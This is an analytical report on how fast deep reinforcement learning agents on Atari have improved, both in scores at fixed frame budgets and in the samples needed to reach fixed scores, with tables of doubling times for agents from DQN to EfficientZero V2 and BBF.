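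Standard MuZero scored 2,041%, 2.8 times MuZero Reanalyze's 731%, using 100 times as many frames. That corresponds to a power-law exponent of 0.22. But MuZero Reanalyze was adapted to learn more from each sample, so standard MuZero would presumably have scored below 731% at 200 million frames. The exponent therefore probably understates how much standard MuZero gained from the extra frames.

MEME, which Kapturowski and colleagues built from Agent57, allows a cleaner comparison because they report scores for the same agent at both budgets. Its median score was 848% at 200 million frames and 1,185% at 1 billion. The improved MuZero of 2021 also has scores at two budgets. This report uses the lower of its two published figures for 200 million frames.

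| Comparison | Frames | Median | Exponent | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorner's three growth rates | | | 0.28 | 21% |
| MuZero Reanalyze and MuZero, 2019 | 200 million and 20 billion | 731% and 2,041% | 0.22 | 17% |
| MEME, 2022 | 200 million and 1 billion | 848% and 1,185% | 0.21 | 16% |
| Improved MuZero, 2021 | 200 million and 2 billion | 1,006% and 1,332% | 0.12 | 9% |

Returns diminish steeply. Doubling the median takes about 22 times the frames with an exponent of 0.22, and about 300 times with 0.12. Given the confidence intervals on MEME's two scores, its exponent could lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.29, so the differences between the rows may mean little. The median's exponent also hides differences between games. Extra frames helped MEME most on the games where it was weaker. Its score at the 25th percentile, a quarter of the way up from its worst game, rose from 282%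 to 478% over the same range of frames, or about 26% per doubling.

### The games that the median leaves out

MuZero, with the highest median of its time, had learned almost nothing on several games. It scored above the human baseline on 51 of the 57, and on most of the other six it was no better than random play or not much better. Agent57 had a lower median, 1,933%, but beat the baseline on all of them:

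| Game | MuZero, 20 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 197% |
| Pitfall! | 3% | 284% |
| Private Eye | 22% | 115% |
| Skiing | −101% | 101% |
| Solaris | −11% | 387% |
| Venture | 0% | 221% |

Badia and colleagues give two reasons these games are hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward. An agent that learns from rewards and explores by occasionally pressing random buttons will almost never get that far. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions lost it time.

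Agent57 gives itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, an idea from an earlier agent, Never Give Up. It learns 32 ways of playing, which differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards. With the lowest γ, 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away, or seven seconds of play, count for little. With the highest, 0.9999, the equivalent is about 10,000 steps, or eleven minutes. As in GDI, a separate component favours whichever of the 32 have been scoring best on the current game. On Skiing, this component soon settled on a long horizon.

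Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, and the last six took another 73 billion. Looking far ahead makes estimates of future reward noisy, and averaging out the noise takes more data. Even then, two of the wins were narrow. On Private Eye, Agent57 averaged 79,716 points against the human baseline of 69,571, with a reported spread of nearly 30,000. Badia and colleagues also used each game's best average during training as its score.

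A record series based on the median shows none of this, so the estimate that larger budgets produced half of the gain leaves out what may have been their most important result.

### Fan's case against decades of play

Fan thinks such results should not count as superhuman, however many games they cover. By his count, Agent57 played each game for 52.7 years, longer than Atari games have existed, so no human record-holder can have practised as much. He also argues that relying on more and more data takes reinforcement learning further from real-world use, where data is scarce. He would call an agent superhuman only if it learns faster than people and reaches a higher final score, and he thinks 200 million frames should be enough.

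The practical argument is strong for machines that must learn by physical trial and error. The comparison with people is weaker, because a human player's practice time doesn't include what they had already learned about how objects behave.

To put the idea into numbers, Fan proposes a measure of learning efficiency:

$$\text{learning efficiency} = \frac{\text{score}}{\text{number of training frames}}$$

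The score can be any summary of the games. Using the median gives these results:

| Agent | Frames | Median | Percentage points per million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI-H³ | 200 million | 1,146% | 5.7 |
| Muesli | 200 million | 1,077% | 5.4 |
| MEME | 200 million | 848% | 4.2 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 1,185% | 1.2 |
| DQN | 200 million | 79% | 0.4 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 0.1 |
| Agent57 | 100 billion (Fan's figure) | 1,933% | 0.02 |

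By this measure, DQN learns about four times as efficiently as MuZero and twenty times as efficiently as Agent57, although MuZero's published variant scored nine times as high as DQN on the same number of frames. MEME's efficiency falls by almost three-quarters as it continues to train, even though its score rises. This happens because of the diminishing returns in the previous calculation. If the score grows as *N*^0.22, score per frame shrinks as *N*^−0.78, so an agent with 100 times the frames looks about 36 times less efficient even if nothing else has changed.

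Dividing scores by the number of frames doesn't change the ranking when agents have equal budgets, and mostly ranks them by budget when they don't. Fan's proposed limit of 200 million frames, without the division, is a better way to compare agents, and so is counting the frames each agent needs to reach the same score.

Fan and Xiao describe GDI-H³'s performance as comparable to Agent57's with 500 times less data. GDI-H³ has twice Agent57's mean score and beat 22 human world records to Agent57's 18, but its median score is 40% lower. The ratio of 500 is based on a rounded frame count for Agent57, and with the actual budget it is 450.

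### The case for counting large-scale training as progress

If DQN could not have used 90 billion frames, an agent that can is better in at least one respect. Researchers had to work out how to keep the network copies used by hundreds of actors reasonably up to date, which of the actors' samples to learn from, and how to keep training stable over such a long run. Badia and colleagues list Agent57's ability to keep benefiting from more computation as a strength, and they also name data efficiency as something to improve.

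Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, provide a way to state this more exactly. They treat a system's value to a user as the benefit of its performance minus the cost of everything it consumes:

$$U = B(\text{performance}) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

Here each *r* is the amount of one resource, such as data, computation, human effort or calendar time, and each *C* is the cost of that amount to the user. Someone with a fast simulator can generate data for very little money. At the $25 per billion frames that Dorner cites for DeepMind Lab, 90 billion frames would cost about $2,250 per game, and training in 12 hours instead of 9.5 days could easily be worth more than that. For someone training a robot, 47 years of experience is out of the question, whatever the budget. A cap on frames amounts to an unusual cost function for data, which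 is zero up to 200 million frames and infinite beyond that.

Because users' costs differ, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count a new system as progress if it extends the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure while at least matching them on the others. In November 2019, with frames and median score as the two measures, MuZero Reanalyze and MuZero were on the front. Ape-X had dropped off because MuZero Reanalyze scored higher with far fewer frames, and R2D2 had dropped off because MuZero beat it on both measures. Agent57 was never on this front, but it would have been on one that counted games above the human baseline.

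Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted score against computation for Atari agents from 20 papers. The Pareto front, meaning the agents that no other agent matched or beat on both measures, consisted of a simple linear agent, an agent trained by evolution strategies (which improve a network by testing random variations of it) and several versions of REACTOR, a 2017 agent. DQN and Rainbow were not on it. The team concluded that researchers had paid little attention to computation at first and more in the later papers. The plot is only a rough guide, because most of the papers reported their computation incompletely and the team had to estimate it from the type of method or from later comparisons. The plot also predates R2D2, MuZero and Agent57.

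The best evidence that large budgets can lead to agents that need fewer samples is MEME, which Kapturowski and colleagues built by looking for what slowed Agent57's learning. MEME trained all 32 of its policies on every sample, whereas Agent57 had trained only the policy that collected it. MEME also let new information spread through the network's estimates without the usual delay, with a safeguard against instability, and reused each sample more often. It beat the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, where Agent57 had needed 78 billion. The reduction in frames ranged from a factor of 9 on Road Runner to 721 on Skiing.

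Even so, 390 million frames is almost twice the usual cap. At 200 million frames, MEME was above the baseline on 54 games, so capped results alone would have shown a very good agent with three games still to solve.

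## How fast do the samples needed for a fixed score fall?

Dorner estimates that the number of frames an agent needs to match DQN's median Atari score halved about every 11 months between 2015 and 2019. The halving time was longer for most harder targets, up to 18 months, although the longest is based on a single improvement. The number of frames needed to beat the human baseline on all 57 games fell 200-fold in 30 months, halving about every four months, but this estimate is based on only two agents.

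### Fixing the score instead of the budget

Dorner takes the final median score of an older agent as the target. For each later agent with a published training curve, Dorner reads off the number of frames at which the curve first reaches that target. Dorner then fits an exponential trend to the successive record lows to get the doubling time. *Rainbow* (2017), for example, reports that Rainbow matched DQN's final median after 7 million frames. DQN had trained for 200 million, so Rainbow's sample efficiency at that score was about 29 times DQN's.

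Dorner fixes the score because gains in score are hard to compare, a problem that also arises outside games. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) give an example from image recognition, where raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%.

Dorner's method follows that of Hernandez and Brown, who measured computation instead of samples. They tracked how much computation it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which started the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. EfficientNet, the most efficient network they measured, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

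Because Dorner counts only samples, an agent can set a record by computing more for each one. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) relates the two quantities:

$$\text{samples} \approx \frac{\text{computation}}{10 \cdot N \cdot B \cdot \sigma}$$

Here *N* is the size of the network, *B* is the number of samples in each update, and σ is the replay ratio, the number of learning updates per environment step. Within limits, a higher replay ratio lets the agent reach the same score with fewer samples but more computation. So an algorithm has a range of sample requirements for a given score, and a published curve shows the one for the replay ratio its developers chose.

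Reusing each sample more often brings diminishing returns. In Kapturowski and colleagues' tests on eight games, MEME's results clearly improved when it used each sample 6 times instead of 3. Going from 6 to 10 uses brought only moderate further gains, on games such as Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, and slowed training.

### Doubling times for four targets

Dorner estimated each doubling time in several ways. The preferred method fits one point per paper, the best result known on the day the paper came out, so papers that bring no improvement flatten the trend. The records-only method fits only the improvements, as in the 12- and 23-month fits for scores. The calendar method fits the standing record continuously up to an end date, and Dorner tried two end dates.

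| Method | DQN's score | Double DQN's score | Dueling network's score | C51's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper | 10.8 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 17.8 |
| Records only | 8.2 | 6.5 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Calendar, to November 2019 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 25.6 |
| Calendar, to August 2020 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 17 | 42.6 |

All values are doubling times for sample efficiency, in months. The headline figures of 11, 10, 15 and 18 months are rounded from the "every paper" row.

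The methods agree fairly well on how fast the number of samples needed to match DQN's score fell. Rainbow matched it with 29 times fewer samples 31 months after DQN, which is equivalent to a halving every six and a half months. The fitted halving times are longer because the record last improved in 2018 and most of the methods include the period without improvement that followed. Part of that gap could be due to missing data, since Dorner had no training curve for MuZero, which may well have improved the record in 2019.

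A later result fits the same trend. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median of 116% on 26 games with 400,000 frames per game. DQN's median on those games is 95.9% with 200 million frames per game. That is a 500-fold reduction in frames over 81 months, or a halving about every nine months. But the comparison covers only 26 of the 57 games, and EfficientZero's mean was still below DQN's, at 190% against 220%. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) also compares agents by the samples they need to reach a fixed score, in this case a human-level interquartile mean on the 26 games.

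Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, while the best score at 200 million frames doubled every 23 months. The two rates would match only if doubling an agent's frames also doubled its score. In the comparisons of similar agents at two budgets, the score grew roughly as the number of frames to the power 0.22 or less. If new algorithms had only moved along the same learning curve faster, an 11-month doubling of sample efficiency would have doubled the best score at 200 million frames every 50 months (11 divided by 0.22). That score actually grew about twice as fast. Presumably the newer agents also kept improving at scores where DQN's curve had already flattened. The comparison is rough, though, because the exponent comes from later agents and larger budgets.

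### One improvement, four answers

The C51 estimates range from 1.2 to 42.6 months, although all four cover nearly the same history. In Dorner's data, the record for reaching C51's score changed only once in three years. Dorner suggests that a misread or noisy curve may have set an extreme record that nobody could beat.

The published figures point to a simpler explanation. C51 appeared in July 2017 with 200 million frames. Rainbow followed 77 days later, and its paper reports that it passed every earlier agent in its comparison, C51 included, by 44 million frames. That is 2.18 doublings of sample efficiency in 2.53 months:

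$$\frac{2.53}{\log_2(200/44)} \approx 1.2 \text{ months}$$

This is exactly the records-only estimate. With just two points, the line has to pass through both, and nothing after October 2017 affects it.

The calendar method gives nearly the opposite result. Suppose the record improves once, by *k* doublings, *a* months after the start of a period lasting *T* months. The least-squares line through that step then rises by

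$$\frac{6\,k\,a\,(T-a)}{T^3} \text{ doublings per month}$$

With *k* = 2.18 and *a* = 2.53, ending in November 2019 (*T* = 27.9) gives a doubling time of about 26 months, and ending in August 2020 (*T* = 36.7) gives about 44. Both are within about a month and a half of Dorner's figures, so the jump was probably Rainbow's and probably real. (The caption to Dorner's table puts the earlier end date in 2018, but that would give about 9 months.)

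The line is nearly flat because the jump came so early. If Rainbow's improvement had come halfway through the longer period, the same method would have given 11 months per doubling instead of 44, with the same total gain. Dividing the whole period by the number of doublings gives 17 months per doubling, regardless of when the jump occurs.

The every-paper estimate of 17.8 months is close to that, partly by luck, because it depends on the publication dates of papers that did not change the record. A few more papers soon after Rainbow or in 2020 would have changed the estimate. I would not read the difference between 11 months for DQN's score and 18 for C51's as evidence that the samples needed fall more slowly for higher scores, since the C51 series also starts two and a half years later and misses the rapid gains of 2015.

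### The frontier of samples against score

Dorner also plots frames against median score for all the agents and marks the Pareto front, which shows the best score available at each number of frames. The front also shows the fewest frames needed to reach each score. Redrawing it for each year shows progress at every cap. Rainbow moved the front in both directions by matching DQN's 79% with 7 million frames instead of 200 million and raising the score at 200 million to 231%.

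The front moved unevenly:

- In 2015, Double DQN, the dueling network and other close relatives of DQN raised it quickly.
- In 2016 it barely moved. C51 was only marginally better than the dueling network, which had appeared 20 months earlier.
- In 2017, other researchers improved C51's method of predicting a range of future rewards and combined it with older ideas, as in Rainbow, and progress resumed.
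- In 2018, Ape-X and R2D2 extended the front to the right, into tens of billions of frames, and this continued in 2019.
- In 2019, the left end, with very few frames, began to move as well, partly because researchers retuned Rainbow for small budgets.
- In 2020, up to August, only the left end moved.

Dorner guesses that by 2016 researchers had used up the previous year's easy improvements and needed a new idea. C51 supplied one, though it moved the front only slightly itself. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018), another version of the paper by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, allows for such cases. It counts a method slightly below the front as progress if it differs enough from the leading approach, because it may move the front later, when the leading approach stalls.

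The plot's points below 10 million frames are medians over 26 games, and the rest are medians over 57. When a paper's final score disagreed with its training curve, Dorner used the larger number, which was usually the final score. Intermediate points come only from the training curves, so the front is probably somewhat too steep just before 200 million frames.

### Beating the human score on all 57 games

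Kapturowski and colleagues chose a fixed target for MEME, the human baseline on every game, because a fixed budget encourages researchers to disregard games that are too hard to learn within it. Agent57 had needed 78 billion frames per game to reach that target. MEME needed 390 million, which is 200 times fewer, or 505 million with sticky actions.

Agent57 appeared in March 2020 and MEME in September 2022. The rate over those 30 months depends on which games one compares:

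| Comparison of Agent57 and MEME | Saving in frames | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Last of the 57 games to pass the baseline | 200-fold | 3.9 months |
| Average saving per game | 63-fold | 5.0 months |
| Median saving per game | 35-fold | 5.8 months |
| Road Runner, the smallest saving | 9-fold | 9.5 months |
| Skiing, the largest saving | 721-fold | 3.2 months |

The 200-fold figure compares each agent's slowest game. Agent57's was Skiing, where the human baseline is unusually hard to beat. Badia and colleagues list scores of −17,098 for random play, −4,337 for the human and −3,272 for a perfect run, so an agent has to get 92% of the way from random to perfect play to match the human. MEME needed 721 times fewer frames than Agent57 on Skiing, or about 108 million, and its own slowest game took 390 million. Much of the 200-fold saving therefore comes from one very slow game in Agent57's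 results. On the median game the saving was 35-fold, which is still a very fast decline.

Saving samples is also easier soon after somebody first reaches a target. Agent57's developers wanted to pass the baseline on every game and had little reason to limit samples, while MEME's developers, three of whom had worked on Agent57, set out to use fewer. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match new results in other games fell similarly fast at first. It fell 8-fold in a year for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, and 5-fold in two months for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. They warn against comparing these rates with their 16-month figure for image recognition, because the rates cover short periods and mostly the work of one research group.

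An estimate from two points also leaves out any later period without improvement, as the records-only estimate for C51 does. If no agent improved on MEME for another 30 months, the average halving time would rise from four months to eight.

The 200-fold saving may understate progress because it is measured from Agent57's 78 billion frames, and no earlier agent had reached the target with any number of frames. Hernandez and Brown think making a result possible for the first time is often the larger advance. They suggest a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Dorner accepts the point but replies that many tasks already solved in simulation, such as driving, would be valuable in the real world if agents could learn them from fewer samples.

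### Errors in reading published curves

Dorner took the sample counts from plots in other people's papers, interpolating when a plot was too coarse to read exactly and leaving out plots with unclear axes. Seven of the 13 agents with usable curves have theirs from the Rainbow paper, which makes those seven easier to compare with each other.

The curves rarely reach the final scores reported in the same papers. The shortfall was second largest for DQN, where the trend starts. A curve that is too low reaches any target score too late, so DQN may look less efficient than it was, and progress after it may look faster than it was.

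Because learning curves flatten, a slightly higher target score can take many more samples to reach. On Beam Rider, DQN had four-fifths of its final score after a quarter of its frames. Hernandez and Brown found the same problem with AlexNet, which got to within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy in 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured reduction in training compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time about 18 months instead of 16.

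Counting samples up to the first crossing also introduces bias. Scores fluctuate during training, so a curve hovering just below the target will eventually reach it by chance. This happens to every agent, but the record is the lowest count, so it tends to come from the luckiest curve. A lucky record then stands until another agent beats it.

Tuning is potentially a larger problem. Developers of the older agents cared about the final score and had no reason to make scores rise quickly early in training. Kielak's *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) showed that a simple change let DQN-type agents match their usual results on games such as Pong with 5% to 10% of the data. Hernandez and Brown saw a smaller effect in image recognition, where smoothing the schedule that lowers the learning rate often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without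 meaningfully changing final accuracy.

As a rough calculation, an 11-month doubling time gives 5.2 doublings over the 57 months from DQN to MuZero. If better tuning would have let DQN reach its own score with half the frames, and later agents would not have gained similarly, 4.2 doublings remain and the doubling time is about 14 months. If DQN could have reached its score with a quarter of the frames, the doubling time is about 18 months.

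Dorner doubts that the effect is large, because the early agents would then lie well above the fitted line, and they don't seem to. This only partly rules out a large effect. If researchers had paid steadily more attention to sample efficiency over the years, the whole line would be steeper and the early points wouldn't stand out.

Finally, the counts cover only the run that produced the finished agent. Retraining OpenAI Five from scratch with its final design took less than a third as long as the original training, during which its developers kept changing the network. Part of that gap arose because the game itself also changed about every two weeks. MEME's reported results took six runs of a billion frames on each of 57 games, or 342 billion frames, not counting the runs used to tune its settings on eight of those games. Someone training a robot would have to run such trials too, unless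 the settings could be tuned in simulation first, as Dorner suggests.

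## How fast is progress when agents get only 100,000 steps?

With a cap of 100,000 steps per game, the best median score doubled about every 11 months between March 2019 and November 2021, roughly twice as fast as with 200 million frames. Over the next 28 months, it rose by less than a fifth. Growth in the mean and interquartile mean also slowed, so the slowdown isn't specific to the median. The size of the slowdown is much less certain, because some of the key scores come from only three training runs per game.

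### The record series

SimPLe produced the first scores on the 26 games of Atari 100k in March 2019. Data-efficient Rainbow, an ordinary Rainbow with its settings changed for small budgets, followed three months later, and OTRainbow, another retuned version, followed in 2020. CURL, DrQ and SPR, also from 2020, are designed to learn more from each image. CURL trains its network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same scene, DrQ shifts images slightly to give the network more varied training data, and SPR trains its network to predict its own internal description of the next images.

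*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* lists the published scores of most of these agents. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) later retrained several of them 100 times per game in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. *Bigger, Better, Faster* gives aggregate scores from those re-runs. The table uses the re-runs for data-efficient Rainbow and for two of the interquartile means.

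| First published | Agent | Runs per game | Median | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | SimPLe | 5 | 14.4% | 44.3% | about 23% |
| June 2019 | Data-efficient Rainbow | 100 (re-run) | 18.9% | 35.0% | 18.3% |
| March 2020 | OTRainbow | 5 | 20.4% | 26.4% | |
| April 2020 | CURL | 20 | 17.5% | 38.1% | |
| April 2020 | DrQ | 5 | 26.8% | 35.7% | 28.0% (re-run) |
| July 2020 | SPR | 10 | 41.5% | 70.4% | 33.7% (re-run) |
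| November 2021 | EfficientZero | 3 | 109.0% | 194.3% | 102.0% |
| May 2023 | BBF | 50 | 91.7% | 224.7% | 104.5% |
| March 2024 | EfficientZero V2 | | 128.6% | 242.8% | about 126% |
| November 2026 | MeanQ-BBF | 5 | | | 96% |

Which agents set records depends on the measure. BBF had the best mean of its time and, narrowly, the best interquartile mean, but its median was well below EfficientZero's. Data-efficient Rainbow had a higher median than SimPLe but a lower mean and interquartile mean.

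Two of the medians need correcting. EfficientZero's main results table gives 13,781.9 points for Q*bert, but the three runs listed in the appendix average 14,448.5. Q*bert happens to be one of the two middle games, so the higher figure raises the median from 109.0% to 111.6%, which is the value in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. The other case is Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, who report a mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%. Their own game scores work out at 268% and 123.5%. (The same calculation reproduces the published figures for BBF and EfficientZero, so the slip is probably theirs.)

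The interquartile means for SimPLe and EfficientZero V2 are also calculated from per-game averages. That method gives 104% for EfficientZero and 108% for BBF, slightly higher than the published figures, which are calculated from individual runs.

The last row, MeanQ-BBF, isn't a record, because BBF's published score with its usual eight updates per step is higher. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of BBF side by side and averaged their estimates of future reward. To save computing time, they made only two updates per step. With two updates, MeanQ-BBF scored 96% and plain BBF 84%, so the averaging seems to help. The improvement took about eight times the GPU time.

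A higher score than EfficientZero V2's may well exist by now. If so, the doubling times after 2021 given below are too long.

### What EfficientZero changed

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero Reanalyze, which its developers found did badly with so little data. Their own version of MuZero Reanalyze had a median of 22.7%, which they blamed on three problems. First, MuZero learns its model of the game only from rewards and from its own estimates of values and good actions, which provide very little information per step. EfficientZero also predicts its internal description of the next screen and compares the prediction with the description it forms when that screen arrives, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. Second, the exact timing of rewards is hard to predict. When a Pong player has let the ball go past, it is easy to see that a point will be lost soon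 but hard to say on which frame, so EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. Third, old samples record the choices of an earlier, worse player, so EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards from older samples and fills in the rest by searching ahead with its current model. Without the first change the median falls from 109% to 34%, without the second to 55%, and without the third to 84%.

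### What BBF changed

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reached about the same interquartile mean without planning. It started from SR-SPR, a version of SPR that periodically resets parts of its network, and replaced the usual three-layer network with a 15-layer one whose layers are each four times as wide. Enlarging SR-SPR's network without other changes had made it perform worse, apparently because a large network trained repeatedly on a few samples overfits them. BBF therefore resets more drastically: every 40,000 updates it reinitializes the last layers and moves the earlier ones halfway back towards random values. After each reset it first learns from ten steps of actual reward at a time, which is fast but inaccurate, and then shortens this to three. Over the same period it raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997, so that distant rewards gradually count for more. It also shrinks the network's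 weights slightly at each update and keeps SPR's prediction task, which closely resembles the one EfficientZero depends on most. Removing that task made BBF substantially worse. I think the best clue to where the gains of these years came from is that two such different agents both depend on the same idea.

### Doubling times before and after EfficientZero

The median score rose from 14.4% with SimPLe in March 2019 to 109% with EfficientZero in November 2021. That is 2.9 doublings in 32 months, or one every 11 months. A least-squares line through the six record medians up to that point also gives a doubling time of 11 months.

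From EfficientZero to EfficientZero V2 took another 28 months, and the median grew by a factor of 1.18:

$$28 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (128.6/109.0)} \approx 117 \text{ months}$$

The other measures also slowed, though by different amounts:

| Measure | March 2019 to November 2021 | November 2021 to March 2024 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as published | 11 | 117 | 19 |
| Median, from game scores | 11 | 191 | 19 |
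| Mean, from game scores | 15 | 61 | 23 |
| Interquartile mean, from game averages | 15 | 100 | 24 |

All values are score doubling times in months. If EfficientZero V2 still held the record in November 2026, the median score would have doubled every 29 months since SimPLe.

Up to 2021, scores rose about twice as fast under the cap of 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) as under the cap of 200 million frames, where the median doubled every 21 to 23 months. I wouldn't conclude that small budgets are easier to improve on in general, because progress on a new target tends to be fast in the first few years. Researchers had been building on DQN at 200 million frames since 2015, while hardly anyone had tried to do well with 400,000 frames before 2019.

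### How many runs does it take to rank two agents?

Training the same agent twice on the same game can give very different scores. The network starts from random values, the agent explores at random, and with only two hours of play, a lucky early discovery can affect the rest of training. Most papers on Atari 100k before 2021 nevertheless used three or five runs per game and reported the result as a single number.

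Agarwal and colleagues measured how much results vary when a study uses only a few runs. They trained OTRainbow, CURL, SPR and two configurations of DrQ 100 times on each of the 26 games, and data-efficient Rainbow 200 times, for a total of 18,200 runs. These would have taken one graphics processor between six and a half and ten years. They then simulated typical small studies by drawing a few runs at random from this collection and computing the median, and repeated this 100,000 times.

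Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median takes closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 commonly assumed. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −9 to +18 percentage points, so a typical study could not have shown which was better. They also compared SPR with a hypothetical agent whose scores were a fixed percentage higher. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they compared SPR with itself, the two medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs on each side.

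Using only a few runs also biases the median. SPR's expected median is about 3 percentage points higher with five runs than with 100, a difference equal to more than a third of its real lead over DrQ. The size and even the direction of this bias vary by agent, so it doesn't cancel out when agents are compared.

The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median and varies much less with the number of runs. Between three runs and 100, SPR's expected median shifts by 5 percentage points and its expected interquartile mean by 0.6.

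Some published rankings were wrong. The re-runs suggest that data-efficient Rainbow beats OTRainbow, the reverse of the published result. CURL's published scores were the best of ten evaluations during training. Scored the same way, data-efficient Rainbow far exceeded them, though CURL had supposedly improved on it. Fixing the random seeds, a common suggestion, would not have helped. Two sets of 100 runs with identical seeds were barely correlated, because graphics processors don't always carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way.

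### What the noise does to the records

Records tend to go to lucky runs, so noise on this scale could distort the whole series.

Even so, dropping OTRainbow and using the 100-run medians for data-efficient Rainbow, DrQ (31.3%) and SPR (39.6%) still gives an early doubling time of 11 months. The median grew more than sevenfold between SimPLe and EfficientZero, so errors of a few percentage points have little effect on the estimate.

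Differences between runs matter a great deal after 2021. The published scores for all three EfficientZero runs give medians of 116%, 91% and 109% of the human level. The medians vary this much because few games have scores near the middle. In the second run, the two middle games were Freeway at 74% and Q*bert at 108%, so one game crossing the human level could move the median a long way.

If the developers had done only one run, the starting median could have been 91% or 116%. A rise from 91% to EfficientZero V2's published 128.6% would mean a doubling every 56 months, while a rise from 116% to the recalculated 123.5% would mean one every 26 years. We can conclude little more from the median than that growth was slower after 2021 than before.

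Individual games give somewhat firmer evidence that there was growth at all. EfficientZero V2 outscored EfficientZero on 21 of the 26, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. (The margins were tiny on a few of them, and it did lose Freeway entirely, scoring 0 where EfficientZero had 21.8.)

### Has progress run into a ceiling?

Scores are at or near their maximum in one or two games. A perfect score in Pong is 21 points, or 118% on the human-normalised scale, and EfficientZero averaged 20.1. Pong was also one of the two middle games that set EfficientZero's median, so further gains in Pong could barely raise it. The record median can double again only if scores in other games pass Pong's and keep rising.

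Most games still have plenty of room for improvement. EfficientZero V2 beats the human baseline on 15 of the 26 games, one more than EfficientZero and three more than BBF, but it scores 35% or less on ten of the other 11. It gets 1,974 points on Seaquest against the human's 42,055, and about 100 on Private Eye against 69,571. Agent57 passed the human on both using billions of frames, so agents can learn these games, but nobody has found a way for them to do it in two hours of play.

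The optimality gap measures this shortfall as the average amount by which an agent misses the human level, counting games above that level as zero. Calculated from individual runs, the gap fell from 58% for SPR to 37% for EfficientZero and 34% for BBF. Calculated from game averages, it is 37% for EfficientZero, 31% for BBF and 34% for EfficientZero V2. EfficientZero V2 has the highest median but is slightly worse than BBF by this measure, because the gains of 2024 were mostly in games that agents already played well. On Asterix, for example, EfficientZero V2 scored 743%, compared with 306% for EfficientZero.

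The choice of metric explains only part of the slowdown. Switching from the median to the mean shortens the later doubling time from ten years or more to about five, which is still four times as long as the earlier doubling time.

Researchers had also begun to pursue goals besides higher scores. BBF's developers put much of their effort into reducing computation, and matched EfficientZero with at most a quarter as much. Wang and colleagues designed EfficientZero V2 to handle many kinds of task. They tested it on 66 tasks, including 40 simulated control problems that the original EfficientZero could handle only in a crude form. They also cut the search on Atari from 50 simulated moves per decision to 16. More recently, *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests its agent on 87 environments and emphasizes how little time it takes to train. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning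 via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on stable training and describes its Atari 100k scores as competitive.

Once two agents had passed the human level on the headline number, raising it further brought less recognition. BBF's developers acknowledged the benchmark's "apparent saturation" and proposed the harder goal of matching Rainbow's final score within two hours on 55 games with sticky actions. I suspect this shift in interest explains a good part of the slowdown, and the games that remain difficult explain much of the rest. Separating the two causes would require researchers to put as much effort into raising the median as they did from 2019 to 2021, which nobody has done.

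### Five hundred times less data than DQN

EfficientZero became known for roughly matching DQN's score with 500 times fewer frames. Since 500 is about 2⁹, the number of frames needed halved nine times in 81 months, or once every nine months.

One way the comparison favors EfficientZero is that DQN may not have needed its full budget, since learning curves on easy games flatten early. If DQN had come close to its final median on these games after 100 million frames, the reduction in frames would be 250-fold and the halving time about ten months. If it had done so after 50 million, the halving time would be nearly 12 months. Only a very large error of this kind would change the halving time much, because each factor of two removes just one of the nine halvings.

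The choice of games matters more. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the 26 games in Atari 100k don't require advanced exploration or memory. The set also excludes games such as Montezuma's Revenge. DQN's median is 96% on the 26 games and 79% on the full set. A result on this easier subset can't show that an agent would keep its 500-fold advantage on games where useful experience is harder to get.

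*Bigger, Better, Faster* also tests BBF, with sticky actions, on the 29 games that Atari 100k leaves out of a 55-game set. These games were considerably harder for BBF, but they were also harder for DQN. BBF roughly matched DQN's score on both the 26 Atari 100k games and the other 29, using 500 times less data. BBF appeared 99 months after DQN, so the halving time on this broader set is 11 months, the same as Dorner's estimate from much earlier agents.

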